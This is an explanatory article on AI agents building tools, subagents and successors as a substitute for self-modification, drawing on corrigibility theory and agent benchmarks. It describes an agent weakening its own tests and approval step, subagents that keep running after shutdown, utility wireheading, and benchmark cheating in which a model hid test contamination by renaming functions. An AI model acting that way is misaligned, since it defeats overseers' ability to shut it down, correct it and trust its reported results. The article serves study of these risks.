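# Building tools, subagents and successors as a substitute for AI self-modification

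## What do self-modification, tools, subagents and successors mean here?

In AI research, self-modification means an AI agent changing its own weights, code or goals. An agent is a system that takes actions in pursuit of a goal, rather than only answering questions, and its weights are the numbers, set by training, that determine what its neural network computes. Forbidding self-modification is an obvious precaution, but an agent that is forbidden to edit itself can often write a program, start a second agent or build a replacement that does what the edited version would have done. How much a ban helps depends on how well these substitutes work.

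Suppose a law office uses an agent to sort legal documents. A language model reads each file and puts it in one of a couple of hundred categories. The office forbids the agent to alter its own weights or code. The agent is mediocre because it reads each file once and goes by general impression, so it mixes up categories that differ in a single legally decisive fact. Checking every file against a list of such facts would work better, but the rule stops the agent from rewriting itself to do this.

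It leaves the agent many other options. The agent can write a script that runs the checks and returns a category. It can keep notes on its past mistakes and read them before each batch. It can start a second agent and give it the doubtful files. It can train a small model on files the office has already sorted, then use that model on new files. Or it can build a complete replacement that uses the better method from the start, and redirect the office's inbox to it.

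*SIA* (Hebbar, Manawat and colleagues, 2026) describes a close real counterpart to this task. A language model read the facts of Chinese criminal cases and picked from 191 charges, with separate charges for ordinary theft, theft of public property and embezzlement. A second AI agent improved this system, sometimes by rewriting the software around the model and sometimes by retraining the model's weights. The software it arrived at was a rather old-fashioned script that weights short runs of characters by how distinctive they are and draws straight-line boundaries between the charges.

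### Names for the things an agent builds

A tool is a program that the agent runs for a set purpose and that pursues no goal of its own. The checking script is a simple tool.

A subagent is a goal-pursuing process that the agent starts and that works alongside it, like the second agent with its pile of doubtful files. Commercial products already make this routine. According to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, the manual page for this feature in its coding agent Claude Code, each subagent has its own instructions, tools, permissions and context window (the text that a model can take into account at one time). It works in that window and sends back a summary. A subagent is defined in a short text file, which a user can ask Claude to write. Claude Code usually loads the new file within seconds.

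A successor is an agent built to take over from the one that built it. The office's replacement sorter would be a modest example. A more ambitious one would be an AI system that designs and develops its own next generation with no human help. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company had not reached this point by mid-2026. By then, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that went into Anthropic's codebase, but people still chose most of the goals.

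The small trained model can fall under any of these headings, depending on its use. If it takes in a file and returns a category, it is a tool. If it runs in a loop with an assignment and its own tools, it is a subagent. If the first agent then stops and the small model takes over the inbox, it is a successor.

AI agents can train other models. In *PostTrainBench*, Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) gave agents a raw language model, one graphics processor and ten hours to train the model for a particular test. In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 trained a small Google model that initially scored zero on a set of programming problems. Its first full training job ran out of time after almost six hours. The agent then cut the data from about 200,000 examples to 20,000, trained again, fixed an error in the evaluation and reached 37.3%, for $4.62 in model fees. Across all the tests, the best agent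 averaged 23.2%, while the versions tuned by the models' makers averaged 51.1%. By November, *TrainExplorer* (2026), a team of agents that draws its training strategies from the research literature, had reached 39.0% on the same benchmark. Agents still trail the professionals on average, but the gap is closing fast.

External construction means building a tool, subagent or successor outside oneself. The office's rule is a narrow prohibition. It forbids the AI from editing its own weights or code, but it doesn't forbid the result of that edit, which would be a better way of sorting files.

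Self-modification, the forbidden act, is a real possibility for current systems. Liu (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, gave an open model with 27 billion parameters access to its weights, its graded answers and the means to run itself. Without a training run, the model diagnosed a failure, edited the weights responsible and became 6.6 points more accurate on problems it had never seen. Size seems to matter, since in one family of models only the largest improved, while the smaller ones made no edit or broke themselves.

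Some cases fit more than one of these terms. In experiments from Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, a coding agent doing routine maintenance retrained and replaced the model that powered future instances of itself. This is self-modification if those instances count as the same agent and succession if they do not.

### An agent inside its world

This puzzle doesn't arise in most of the theory of rational choice, because the theory puts the agent outside the world it acts on. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) uses two characters to explain the difference between such an agent and one that is part of its world. The paper is a survey from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI safety.

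Alexei is playing a video game. He interacts with it only by seeing the screen and pressing buttons on the controller, and the game's designers fixed those inputs and outputs in advance. He is smart enough to model the whole game in his head. Since he isn't part of the game, nothing he does in it can alter his brain, and he never has to think about himself.

Alexei fits the textbook account of rational choice well. The agent has a set of actions and a function *f* that gives the value of each action's outcome, and it picks the action *a* for which *f*(*a*) is highest. The purest example is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal learner. AIXI considers every environment that a computer could simulate, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and chooses the action with the highest expected reward across them. No computer can run AIXI itself, so it is more powerful than any environment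 it considers and cannot be part of one. Demski and Garrabrant call such agents dualistic.

Emmy, the other character, is an embedded agent. She is a physical part of the world she is trying to improve, so she can affect her own code and hardware. Demski and Garrabrant give four features of such an agent. It has no well-defined input and output channels, and it is smaller than its environment, so it cannot hold a full model of it. It can also reason about and improve itself, and its parts are similar to those of its environment.

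The document sorter is like Emmy. Its weights are a file on a disk, and the script it writes is another file, perhaps on the same disk. The same processors run both. If the sorter were like Alexei, it would only take in files and put out categories, and the office would need no rule against self-modification, because no category could change the sorter's weights. Even a player whose controller let him build machines inside the game could never build another player.

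That is why Demski and Garrabrant can list making tools, making successors and plain learning together as ways an embedded agent can improve, and why the argument that building and self-modification are equivalent starts from this picture. They also describe a danger that Alexei never faces. An agent with a large aim, such as saving the world, might start a subagent whose only job is to make money. The two agents then have different goals, and the subagent may propose plans that destroy the world to make more money.

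### Weights and scaffold

It is already hard to say what counts as a current AI agent "itself", because the agent has two very different parts. One is the language model, meaning the weights. The other is the scaffold, which many engineers call the harness. It is everything around the weights that makes the model an agent: prompts, tools, memory files and control code.

The control code runs a loop, which Rank and colleagues describe in a few steps. The scaffold shows the model the text so far. The model replies, and if the reply contains a request to use a tool, the scaffold carries the request out, adds the result to the text and shows the model the whole thing again. Without that loop a language model produces text and stops. Gertler, Novelli and Floridi (2026), in *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness*, divide the scaffold into eight parts:

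- planning of the work;
- context and memory;
- the interfaces to tools;
- standing instructions;
- the sandbox, which limits the files and networks that the agent's code can reach;
- permissions, which settle what the agent may do without asking;
- checks and logs;
- the runtime that handles retries and time limits.

What the same weights can do depends heavily on the scaffold. Gertler and colleagues cite a test of 50 app-development tasks in which Claude Opus 4.5 scored 2% in one scaffold and 12% in another, though the comparison did not control for computing effort. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) goes further, concluding that agency lies in the coupling of model and surroundings, not in the model alone.

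The agent's weights and scaffold together determine its policy, the rule for what it does in each situation. The sorter's policy determines which category it assigns to any file it might receive, given the notes it can see at the time.

On the sorter's list, the notes are the hardest to classify. A memory file is part of the scaffold, so in one sense an agent that writes in it is modifying itself. Notes are neither weights nor code, and few offices would consider banning them. But a note saying that missing consent separates theft from a neighbouring category will change how the agent sorts tomorrow, much as an edit to its code would.

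Coding agents now also write riskier parts of the scaffold, including some of their own control code and configuration. Gertler and colleagues describe a hypothetical agent that edits a test to accept incomplete work, then gives a new tool permission to write files, and finally switches off the approval step for that tool. None of these edits changes the weights. They also note that the split between weights and scaffold is not perfectly clean, since developers train models together with particular scaffolds.

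### Corrigibility and the shutdown button

However an AI system is built or changed, the people responsible for it will want to be able to correct it. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) introduced the word "corrigible" for an agent that accepts correction and shutdown by those people without working against them. Such an agent also does not deceive or manipulate its programmers, tends to repair a broken safety measure or at least report it, and preserves their ability to correct it even as it creates new subsystems or modifies itself.

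Almost any goal gives an agent a reason to resist being switched off. Theorists usually write an agent's goal as a utility function, a score over outcomes that the agent tries to maximize. Suppose the sorter's score is the number of files it places correctly. It places none once someone switches it off, so staying on raises the score.

Soares and colleagues studied this in a small model with a shutdown button. The agent acts once, the programmers press the button or leave it alone, and the agent acts again. The programmers have a first attempt at a utility function for the job, *U*<sub>N</sub>, which may contain mistakes, and a second function, *U*<sub>S</sub>, that rewards shutting down. The simple way to combine them into a single function *U* is to let *U* equal *U*<sub>N</sub> if nobody presses the button and *U*<sub>S</sub> if somebody does. But if shutting down scores too low compared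 with doing the job, the agent gains by keeping people away from the button, and if it scores too high, the agent gains by getting someone to press it, by doing harm if necessary.

They set five conditions that *U* has to meet:

1. It gives the agent an incentive to shut down when someone presses the button.
2. It gives the agent no incentive to prevent the press.
3. It gives the agent no incentive to press the button itself or to bring the press about in some other way.
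4. It gives the agent an incentive to build subagents and successors only so far as these obey shutdown commands too.
5. Apart from that, the agent maximises *U*<sub>N</sub>.

Only condition 4 covers the things the agent builds. The sorter could meet the other four conditions and still have started a subagent that ignores the button. When someone pressed the button, the sorter would stop at once, but the subagent would go on moving files. Soares and colleagues knew of no design that met all five conditions, and they proved that the main design they examined gave an agent no reason to sacrifice anything to meet condition 4.

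Later work has often handled this condition separately or left it out. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, restates it as a demand for "corrigible progeny" and judges that earlier proposals meet the five conditions only partially. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) offers a method that satisfies the other four, with an extension for this one. David Thorstad's review of the debate, *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), uses a narrower problem adapted from Elliott Thornley's 2024 formulation, in which the agent shuts down when someone presses the button, does not try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Thorstad does not address whether shutdown is preserved as the system evolves, which he treats as outside the paper's scope. That is a fair way to isolate one problem, but an agent could pass the narrower test and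 still leave other systems running after it shuts down.

The sorter and agents like it raise two questions. The first is whether building a script, a subagent or a successor differs from self-modification in a way that a rule could use. The second is whether banning one achieves anything while the other is still allowed. Answering the first does not settle the second. Even if the two acts are clearly distinct, the ban would be useless if the replacement sorted files exactly as the edited agent would have. Without a clear distinction, a ban might still help, for example by causing a delay or by leaving a new file on the disk that someone at the office can open and read.

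## Why can building something outside do the work of changing oneself?

To the document sorter, the sorter it will be next month and a replacement it might build are much alike. Neither exists yet, both will run on the office's machines, and the sorter can influence either one only through what it does now. Demski and Garrabrant argue from this likeness that, to an embedded agent, "the future self is not privileged". It is one more part of the environment, so an agent that wants its future self to act well has to bring that about as it would anything else.

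Demski and Garrabrant treat building a successor as a case of delegation. An initial agent decides exactly what its successor will be like, but the successor is much more intelligent than the agent that designed it. A person who builds an AI system to help with their goals is in this position, and so is an AI system that has to rely on later versions of itself. Any agent that lasts and learns will have later versions, so keeping its own goals and building a successor that shares them are the same problem. Demski and Garrabrant think that anyone who treats them as separate problems has slipped back into the dualistic picture, in which an agent is outside its environment, like a person playing a video game.

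Changing oneself and building something outside still feel very different to humans. Garrabrant's explanation is that people can change themselves over time much more easily than they can clone themselves and change the clone, and he doesn't think this difference is fundamental. The difference may not hold for software, since copying a file takes one command, while some of the models in Liu's experiments broke themselves when they tried to edit their own weights.

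*Robust Delegation*, the web version of the argument from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives an example in which self-improvement and building a new agent go wrong for the same reason. A quantilizer is an agent designed for caution. It picks at random from, say, the best 1% of a trusted range of actions instead of taking the highest-scoring action, which may score so well only because the scoring is faulty. Nothing in this design gives the agent a reason to preserve its caution, so it may drop that caution when it improves itself, and may just as easily leave it out of a new agent it builds.

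Demski and Garrabrant allow that an agent building something new has to get its goals into it, which in practice is a more direct problem than handing work to a later self. Their argument is also informal and mostly about goals. The sorter's problem, however, is poor sorting, so it needs a way to get better behaviour out of something it builds.

### The relay

Suppose an agent follows policy *P* and has worked out that policy *Q* would serve its goal better. For the sorter, *P* is going by general impression and *Q* is using the checklist. The agent could rewrite its code so that it computes *Q*. It could also leave its code alone and do this:

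1. It writes a separate program that computes *Q*. Given everything observed so far, the program returns the action that *Q* would choose.
2. At each step, the agent passes on to the program what it observes.
3. The agent does what the program says.

For every history of observations *h*, the program returns the action *Q*(*h*) and the agent takes it. So once the program is running, the agent and program together behave exactly as *Q*, even though none of the agent's code has changed.

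An agent that knows enough about *Q* to write the program may still need the program to act on *Q*, because writing a procedure down is often far easier than carrying it out. A person can write a program that sorts a million numbers but would never manage the sorting by hand. Likewise, a language model may write thirty checks correctly and still skip some of them when it reads a long file in one go.

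The relay works only if the agent's original code can already consult an outside source and act on the answer. An agent without this ability would have to change itself first. Agents built on language models have it from the start because of their control loop. The agent also has to remember that the program exists, and a line in its notes is enough for that.

The idea is older than these systems. In a 2008 conference talk, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro imagined designers who give an AI system a revulsion to changing its own source code. He expected a capable system to treat the revulsion as a problem to solve. It might build "proxy agents" to do the modified computations that it could not do itself. Or it might develop an interpreted layer, in which its fixed code reads a second program as data and carries it out. The system can then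 rewrite the second program as often as it likes without changing its own source code. This works like the relay, except that the program is inside the system. The sorter's notes already work a little like an interpreted layer.

*The World Is Bigger!* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) presents a formal model that makes it easy to see why a program can do the same work outside an agent as inside it. The model's environment is made of cells that all change by the same local rule, which is rich enough to run any algorithm. The paper's example is Conway's Game of Life, an endless grid of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends on itself and its eight neighbours. An agent in this environment is a finite patch of cells. Some take in observations, some put out actions, and the rest hold the agent's internal state.

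The model was designed to study agents that must never stop learning, but it fits the relay well. Every cell obeys the same rule, so a pattern that computes *Q* works equally well inside the agent's patch or beside it. The rule can run any algorithm, so such a pattern exists whatever algorithm *Q* is. There is also more room outside, because the patch is finite and the grid is infinite. The model doesn't guarantee that the agent can find or build the pattern, and real agents often can't.

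### What the relay needs

Four conditions have to hold before building can stand in for self-modification:

1. The agent can build the program.
2. The program can reach the means of action, directly or through the agent.
3. The agent follows the program or steps aside for it.
4. There are enough resources to run both.

To build the program, the agent needs permission to create and run files, and it must either know *Q* well enough to write it down or have some way to search for it. The sorter may be sure that a checklist would help but have no idea which facts belong on it. It could still train a small model, though the result would probably only approximate *Q*.

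A script has no effect if it writes perfect categories to a file nobody opens. In a relay, the sorter can already put files into categories, so it only has to copy the script's answer. A successor needs its own access to the inbox, which the sorter may or may not be able to grant. The office has the most control over this step, because it can let the sorter run scripts while keeping the inbox connected only to the sorter.

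If the sorter overrules its script whenever its general impression disagrees, the pair follows a mixture of *P* and *Q*. That mixture will do worst on the files the script was meant for, where a general impression misleads. So the agent has to trust what it built enough to accept answers it can't check one by one. If the agent builds a successor instead, the old agent has to stop, or two sorters will be moving the same files.

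Running both takes memory, computing power and time, and time can be the scarcest. *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) describes an agent that gets a fixed number of computing steps and a fixed amount of memory per turn. If it doesn't finish within those limits, a default action is sent instead. A relay under such a limit has to fit the agent's own work, the program's work and the passing of messages into one turn. If they don't fit, the pair takes the default action, which may well be worse than *P*.

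### An example with numbers

An invented example shows what the relay can be worth. An agent has 20 steps left. It earns 6 points a step under *P* and would earn 10 under *Q*. Changing itself to follow *Q* would subtract 5 points once. Building an outside program that computes *Q* would subtract 15 points, and each step of relaying would subtract 1 more. Either change would take effect from the first step.

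| Choice | Working | Total | Gain over doing nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 20 × 6 | 120 | 0 |
| Self-modification | 20 × 10 − 5 | 195 | 75 |
| External construction | 20 × (10 − 1) − 15 | 165 | 45 |

Building takes more resources of every kind, but it still achieves 45 of the 75 points that self-modification would gain, or 60%. If the agent may not modify itself, building is its best remaining option.

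The share of self-modification's gain that building keeps depends a lot on how long the agent will keep working. Over *T* steps, self-modification gains 4*T* − 5 points and building gains 3*T* − 15. With 5 steps left, building only breaks even. With 10 steps it keeps 15 points of 35, or 43%, and with 100 steps it keeps 285 of 395, or 72%. The share can never reach 75%, because relaying uses up one of the four extra points at every step. If relaying used up all four, building would never produce a net gain, however long the agent worked.

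A successor loses no points to relaying. If the program takes over completely for the same 15 points, the total is 20 × 10 − 15 = 185, which keeps 65 of the 75 points, or 87%. The share approaches 100% as the job gets longer.

The example is more sensitive to its assumption that the agent builds *Q* perfectly. If the program is a rough copy of *Q* that earns 8 points a step instead of 10, the relay totals 20 × 7 − 15 = 125, and nearly all the gain disappears. Below 7.75 points a step, the agent would do better to carry on with *P*. So the agent's skill as a builder can matter more than the overhead of relaying.

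### Models with a place for self-modification

Some formal models of agents that can change themselves cannot represent building an external system as an alternative to self-modification, because of where they draw the boundary between the agent and its environment.

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) starts from the standard model, in which an agent sends actions to its environment and receives percepts back, and splits each action into two parts. One part acts on the world, and the other names the policy the agent will use at the next step. The name could be the text of a program, which an interpreter turns into behaviour. An agent that doesn't modify itself names its current policy every time. The model therefore treats self-modification as a choice separate from everything the agent does to the world.

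"Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents" argues that whether a rational agent would modify itself in ways that harm its own goals depends on how it evaluates the future. One kind of agent judges each future by whatever utility function it will have by then. For example, a chess program might find a bug in its text interface and use it to replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. It would then get a perfect score without winning another game. A second kind doesn't foresee how changes to itself will affect its later behaviour, so it is indifferent to them and may damage itself by accident. A third kind foresees the effect and judges it by its present utility function, so it makes only harmless changes.

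The model can describe the relay. Writing the script is an action on the world, and the script's answers come back as percepts, which the sorter acts on. In the other slot, the sorter names its old policy at every step, so the model records no self-modification. It handles ordinary learning the same way. A policy here covers every possible history, so a learner whose habits change with experience still follows one policy throughout. That definition is reasonable, but it puts the edited sorter and the relaying sorter in different categories, and the model doesn't represent them as two ways to get the same files into the same places.

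The model also could not reproduce the numbers above. Everitt and colleagues assume that neither the agent's utility nor its beliefs about the next percept depend on how it has modified itself. The model therefore cannot include the example's 5-point penalty for self-modification, though it would fully count the losses from building, which occur in the outside world. The agent also starts with the best possible policy and has unlimited computing power, so it would never be using *P* when *Q* was available and would gain nothing from either self-modification or building.

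Everitt and colleagues' model deliberately exaggerates the agent's power over itself, letting it make any change at any moment. They reason that if even this agent makes no harmful use of the self-modification slot, less capable agents will be safe too. That reasoning doesn't cover what the agent builds, because building doesn't use the slot. The model also can't easily represent a successor taking over, because one of the agent's own policies chooses an action at every step forever. The agent can become idle, but it can't leave. As a next step, Everitt and colleagues suggested dropping the assumption that the agent knows which of its actions will modify it. Both of their examples are actions on the world: a robot plugs itself into a computer terminal to patch its own code, and a Mars rover damages its computer by driving into a rock.

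The more recent *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) still keeps a separate class of self-modifying actions, but pairs each with an action that looks the same to an outside observer and modifies nothing, such as a robot only pretending to use a soldering iron on its own circuits. Any policy that includes self-modification can then be turned into an "effective policy" that behaves the same outwardly and never modifies anything. The paper proves that if only outward behaviour affects the agent's utility, one kind of idealised agent, which chooses its whole policy at once, never strictly prefers to modify itself.

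This is about as close as the formal work comes to proving that self-modification is dispensable. But the agent in the proof needs no outside program, because it can adopt any effective policy directly. The sorter can't, because it is unable to compute *Q* with the code it has, and the relay is a way around that limit.

### Models in which the world runs the agent

In *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, Fallenstein and Soares (2014) drop the separate slot for self-modification. A single action in their model determines both what the agent does outwardly, such as moving a robot's arm, and the internal state it leaves itself in. Self-modifying is therefore a choice like any other, as is leaving oneself unchanged, which the model treats as rewriting oneself into an identical agent. The model also includes a probability that the boundary between agent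 and environment is about to break down, after which the cycle of observing and acting no longer describes what happens. It assigns that outcome a single value. A successor that replaces the agent would probably have to count as such a breakdown, because the model cannot describe what the successor does afterwards.

Fallenstein and Soares were building on Orseau and Ring, who had gone further two years earlier. Orseau and Ring develop their model in stages. They start with an agent that has the time and memory limits described above and chooses both an action and its own next policy at every step, much as in the later model of Everitt and colleagues. Next they put the agent's code and memory inside the environment, so the agent can only propose its next policy and the environment determines what that policy will actually be. The agent and environment then no longer need to exchange actions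 and observations, because the environment can read and write anything in the agent's memory directly. In the last stage, the environment also does the agent's computing.

Orseau explained the result in plain words in an interview, Muehlhauser's *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (2013). Take a realistic environment and a block of memory on some computer or robot in it. What is the best way to set the bits in that block at the start, given how much one values the history that will follow? The equation is short. If *h* is the history so far and π is a possible next state of the agent, then the value of *h* is

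*V*(*h*) = Σ<sub>π</sub> ρ(π | *h*) · [γ · *u*(*h*π) + *V*(*h*π)]

Here ρ is the probability that the environment produces π next, *u* is the utility of the history up to that point, and γ is a weight that shrinks over time so that the total stays finite. The best agent is the starting bit string with the highest value among all strings up to a fixed length. The limit represents how much code the programmers are prepared to write.

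This equation has no separate term for self-modification or for external actions. One starting string might carry on as *P*, another might rewrite itself to compute *Q*, and a third might write *Q* elsewhere on the disk and relay its answers. The equation scores each string by the history it leads to, without having to classify what the string does. With the points suitably rescaled, the three choices in the example would score 120, 195 and 165.

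But it matters what the utility function takes as input. Orseau and Ring point out that after the first step, π is best seen as a window onto part of the environment, or even all of it. If the window covers only the agent's original block of memory, a program built elsewhere counts only through what it writes back to that block. If the window also covers the program and its effects, they count directly. The length limit applies only to the starting string, so whatever comes later, inside the block or outside, may be larger than anything the programmers wrote.

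One of their examples is an agent in the Game of Life that scores a point for every moment that its "heart", a particular pattern of cells, survives. Gliders, small patterns that travel across the grid, may come in from outside and destroy the heart. The agent could save it by moving it out of the way, or perhaps by arranging other cells to block the glider. Moving the heart looks like a change to the agent and blocking the glider looks like building a wall, but both earn the same score.

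Orseau and Ring's model can therefore represent the substitution in full, but it is much harder to use. Nobody can solve the equation without knowing ρ, which is in effect the laws of the universe, and Orseau and Ring admit they know little about it. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) notes that the framework gives no way to work out ρ, because it assumes nothing about what the agent observes. Orseau and Ring also concede that their framework makes reasoning about an agent's actions less explicit. When people complained to Orseau that the framework was hard to work with, he said the aim was to get closer to the real world, and blamed the real world for the difficulty.

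This also creates a problem for anyone who wants to write a rule against self-modification. In the model of Everitt and colleagues, the ban is simple. Cutting the list of policy names to one leaves an ordinary agent that cannot change itself. But the relay still works, because it never needed a second name. Orseau and Ring's equation has no such list to cut. They say their framework lets people ask where the agent stops and its environment begins, but they do not answer the question.

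## How much do today's AI systems gain by building instead of changing their weights?

In the invented example of an agent with 20 steps left, building achieved 60% of the gain that self-modification would have. To measure that share for a real system, researchers have to run the same model on the same task in three conditions: unchanged, with better things built around it, and with better weights. Most experiments measure only what building adds, which at least shows whether it helps in practice.

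### Scripts written on the job

In *Live-SWE-agent*, Xia, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave a coding agent only a command line and encouraged it to write its own scripts while it fixed bugs in real software. They started from mini-SWE-agent, an existing scaffold of about 100 lines, and added only text, leaving its control loop unchanged. The opening instructions explain how to write a tool and say that it can serve any purpose and need not be general. After each step, the model also receives a short message asking it to review its work and decide whether a new tool would help.

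The tools are mostly mundane. One edits a file and prints a warning if the text it should replace isn't there. The usual command gives no warning, so an agent can wrongly believe it has changed the file and fixed the problem. Another searches a codebase, skipping irrelevant folders and showing only the first 20 matches to save room in the context window. For a bug in a library-catalogue program, the agent wrote a script that turns the program's specialised record files into readable text. The model could do some of this by chaining ordinary commands, but it would need more steps and have more chances to make a mistake.

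Xia and colleagues tested the agent on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 bug reports from real software projects. The agent had one attempt at each bug.

| Model | Solved without toolmaking | Solved with toolmaking | Extra problems solved | Average cost per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 59.8% | 63.0% | 16 | $0.04, then $0.05 |
| GPT-5 | 65.0% | 68.4% | 17 | $0.28, then $0.27 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.6% | 75.4% | 24 | $0.56, then $0.68 |
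| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.2% | 77.4% | 16 | $0.46, then $0.48 |

These gains are modest. A difference of 16 problems out of 500 could be luck in any one comparison, but luck is a less convincing explanation when all four models improve. Toolmaking cut Claude's failures by about a sixth. On the harder SWE-Bench Pro, Claude solved 45.8% of problems with its own scripts and 43.6% with SWE-agent, a scaffold of nearly 7,000 lines that includes a file viewer and editor designed by people.

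It is less clear how much of the gain comes from the tools themselves. On 50 of the problems, Xia and colleagues also ran Claude without the reminder after each step. It wrote nearly as many tools, 2.9 per problem instead of 3.3, but solved only one more problem than it had with no toolmaking, compared with seven more when it had the reminder. They think the reminder leads to tools that fit the problem better. But stopping to reflect may also help by itself, and they didn't test the reminder without the tools.

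Building tools can make weak models perform worse. On the same 50 problems, the score of GPT-5 nano, the smallest model in the test, fell from 44% to 14%. It didn't understand what the tools were for and often got stuck in a loop. Liu found a similar pattern in models that edited their own weights, where only the largest one improved. An agent therefore seems to need a certain level of skill before either method helps.

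### An agent that rewrites its own code

Xia and colleagues call what their agent does self-evolution, although every script it writes is a separate program, which suggests how hard it is to separate building tools from self-modification. The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2025, has a better claim to the term. It keeps a population of coding agents that propose changes to their own source code, tests the changed agents on coding problems, and keeps the best versions to propose further changes. The underlying model's weights stay fixed, but an agent that edits its own code is still modifying itself.

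Live-SWE-agent solved 39 of 60 problems from SWE-bench Verified (65.0%) with no preparation. Three systems that edit their own code solved fewer. The Darwin Gödel Machine's final agent solved 32 (53.3%) after 1,231 hours of preparation, and a single run cost around $22,000. The Huxley-Gödel Machine solved 56.7% after 512 hours, and the Self-Improving Coding Agent solved 50.0% and ended up in an infinite loop.

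This is the closest thing to a direct comparison between building tools and editing one's own code, but it isn't a fair one. Xia and colleagues took the other systems' results from earlier work instead of rerunning those systems. They also compared final scores rather than each system's improvement from its starting point, so the result can't show how much of the gain from self-modification an agent can get by building tools. It does suggest that an agent barred from editing its own code gives up less than one might expect, at least in programming, where writing helpful scripts is part of the ordinary work.

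More recent systems have gained far more without changing their weights. Huxiu's *递归自我改进* (2026), a Chinese survey of recursive self-improvement, covers a group of systems that revise their scaffold, tools and memory and carry the changes over to later tasks. One of them, ELITE, went from 60.0% to 85.6% on SWE-Bench Pro with the same underlying model. Live-SWE-agent, by contrast, starts afresh with each problem, which may explain some of the difference in gains, though the two systems also began from very different scores.

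### Scaffold changes and weight changes on the same task

SIA, a system built by Hebbar and colleagues at the start-up Hexo Labs, is more useful for measuring what share of the gain comes from building, because it tried both kinds of change on the same tasks. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b did the tasks. After each run, Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the full log of prompts, replies, tool calls and answers, then either rewrote the scaffold or chose a training method and updated gpt-oss-120b's weights.

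One model was therefore improving another, and neither was modifying itself. The experiment still shows how much improvement was possible without changing the weights and how much more came from changing them.

Claude first worked on the scaffold in all three tasks, then turned to the weights once progress stalled. Higher scores are better on all three.

| Task | At the start | Scaffold changes only | Scaffold and weight changes | Scaffold's share of the total gain |
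|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing among 191 criminal charges (accuracy) | 13.5% | 50.0% | 70.1% | 64% |
| Writing a fast program for a graphics processor (speed score) | 0.105 | 0.120 | 1.475 | 1% |
| Cleaning up gene-activity data (accuracy score) | 0.048 | 0.241 | 0.289 | 80% |

The legal task is the one that resembles the document sorter's. Most of the first gain came from the classifying script described earlier, a kind of program that long predates language models. The script learned from 5,332 solved cases, while the language model's weights stayed the same.

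Claude then trained the language model by reinforcement learning. The model wrote many classification scripts, a grader scored each one, and the training shifted the weights towards whatever had produced the better scripts. So one effect of the new weights was to make the model better at building tools.

The 50.0% and 70.1% figures may both be higher than the system would score on cases it has never seen. Hebbar and colleagues describe running each of these scripts on the same 913 test cases that produced the final score, and Claude also saw results from the evaluation data while it revised the scaffold. Hebbar and colleagues acknowledge a related problem: the scaffold and weights are both tuned to one fixed grader, so the system could do well on that grader but be fragile elsewhere.

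On the graphics-processor task, building achieved very little. The model had to write a fast version of one step in AlphaFold 2, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins. Scaffold changes cut the running time to 12,483 microseconds, a speedup of 1.14 times. After weight training it was 1,017 microseconds, 14 times faster than at the start. The 1% in the table exaggerates the contrast somewhat, because the score is 1,500 divided by the running time and so rises steeply as programs get fast. Measured in microseconds saved, the scaffold's share of the total improvement is still only about 13%.

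The gene data best shows what weight changes contribute. Measurements of gene activity in single cells contain many false zeros, and an existing program, MAGIC, estimates the missing values. With its weights fixed, the system tuned MAGIC's settings but could not get past a score of 0.241. The first retrained version of the model then raised the score to 0.289 by adding two lines of code that round the estimates to whole numbers no smaller than zero, since they represent counts of molecules.

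Hebbar and colleagues conclude that weight updates give a model knowledge that no scaffold edit can supply. This looks too strong for the rounding step, because its two lines of code would fit in a scaffold. The unmodified model just never thought of them. In the terms of the relay, the system lacked *Q*, but once somebody has *Q*, it can be stored outside the weights. Even the fast graphics program is a file that an agent with its original weights could run.

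If that is right, building's share of the gain can be low either because the agent needs new weights every time it does the task, or because it needs better weights (or a better adviser) only once, to find the program. The legal task probably involves some of both. The experiment can't separate them, and it never trained the weights without improving the scaffold first, so nobody knows how far weight changes alone would have gone.

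The shares of 64%, 1% and 80% come from only three tasks and one system, too few to support an average. They do show that building can recover most of the gain from changing weights on one task and almost none on another. A ban on weight changes therefore doesn't reliably hold a system back, but the two routes aren't interchangeable for systems like these.

### Agents that train other models

The PostTrainBench scores allow a similar calculation for agents that train another model to do the work. The untrained models scored 7.5% and the versions tuned by their makers scored 51.1%, so the makers' tuning added 43.6 points. The best agent in March 2026 achieved 36% of that gain, and TrainExplorer achieved 72% in November. The agents had ten hours on a single processor, while the makers' training usually takes thousands of processor hours.

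The low starting score slightly exaggerates the agents' gains. Untrained models often fail because they give their answers in the wrong format, and Rank and colleagues found that the same models scored 18.1% when the prompt included a few worked examples. In March, a better prompt could have produced about two thirds of the best agent's gain from training. TrainExplorer scores well above what a few examples can achieve.

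Agents do best when the successor has one narrow job. Rank and colleagues had an agent train a small Google model to make function calls, which are requests to other software in an exact format. The agent's model scored 89%, while Google's own version scored 67%. Google was making a general assistant and the agent was training only for this test, so the result doesn't show that the agent is the better engineer. But the document sorter would also need a model for only one task.

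Some of the apparent skill came from cheating. In a later batch of runs, a language model acting as judge flagged 23 cases in which agents had trained on test material. Claude Opus 4.6, the top scorer, accounted for 12 of them in 84 runs. In one, it hid the copying by renaming the functions in the test problems. Kimi K2.5 gave up on training and submitted a ready-made model. Rank and colleagues scored flagged runs as if the agent had achieved nothing, so the published results already account for the cheating the judge caught. An agent that builds a successor to raise a score may produce one that has only learned the test.

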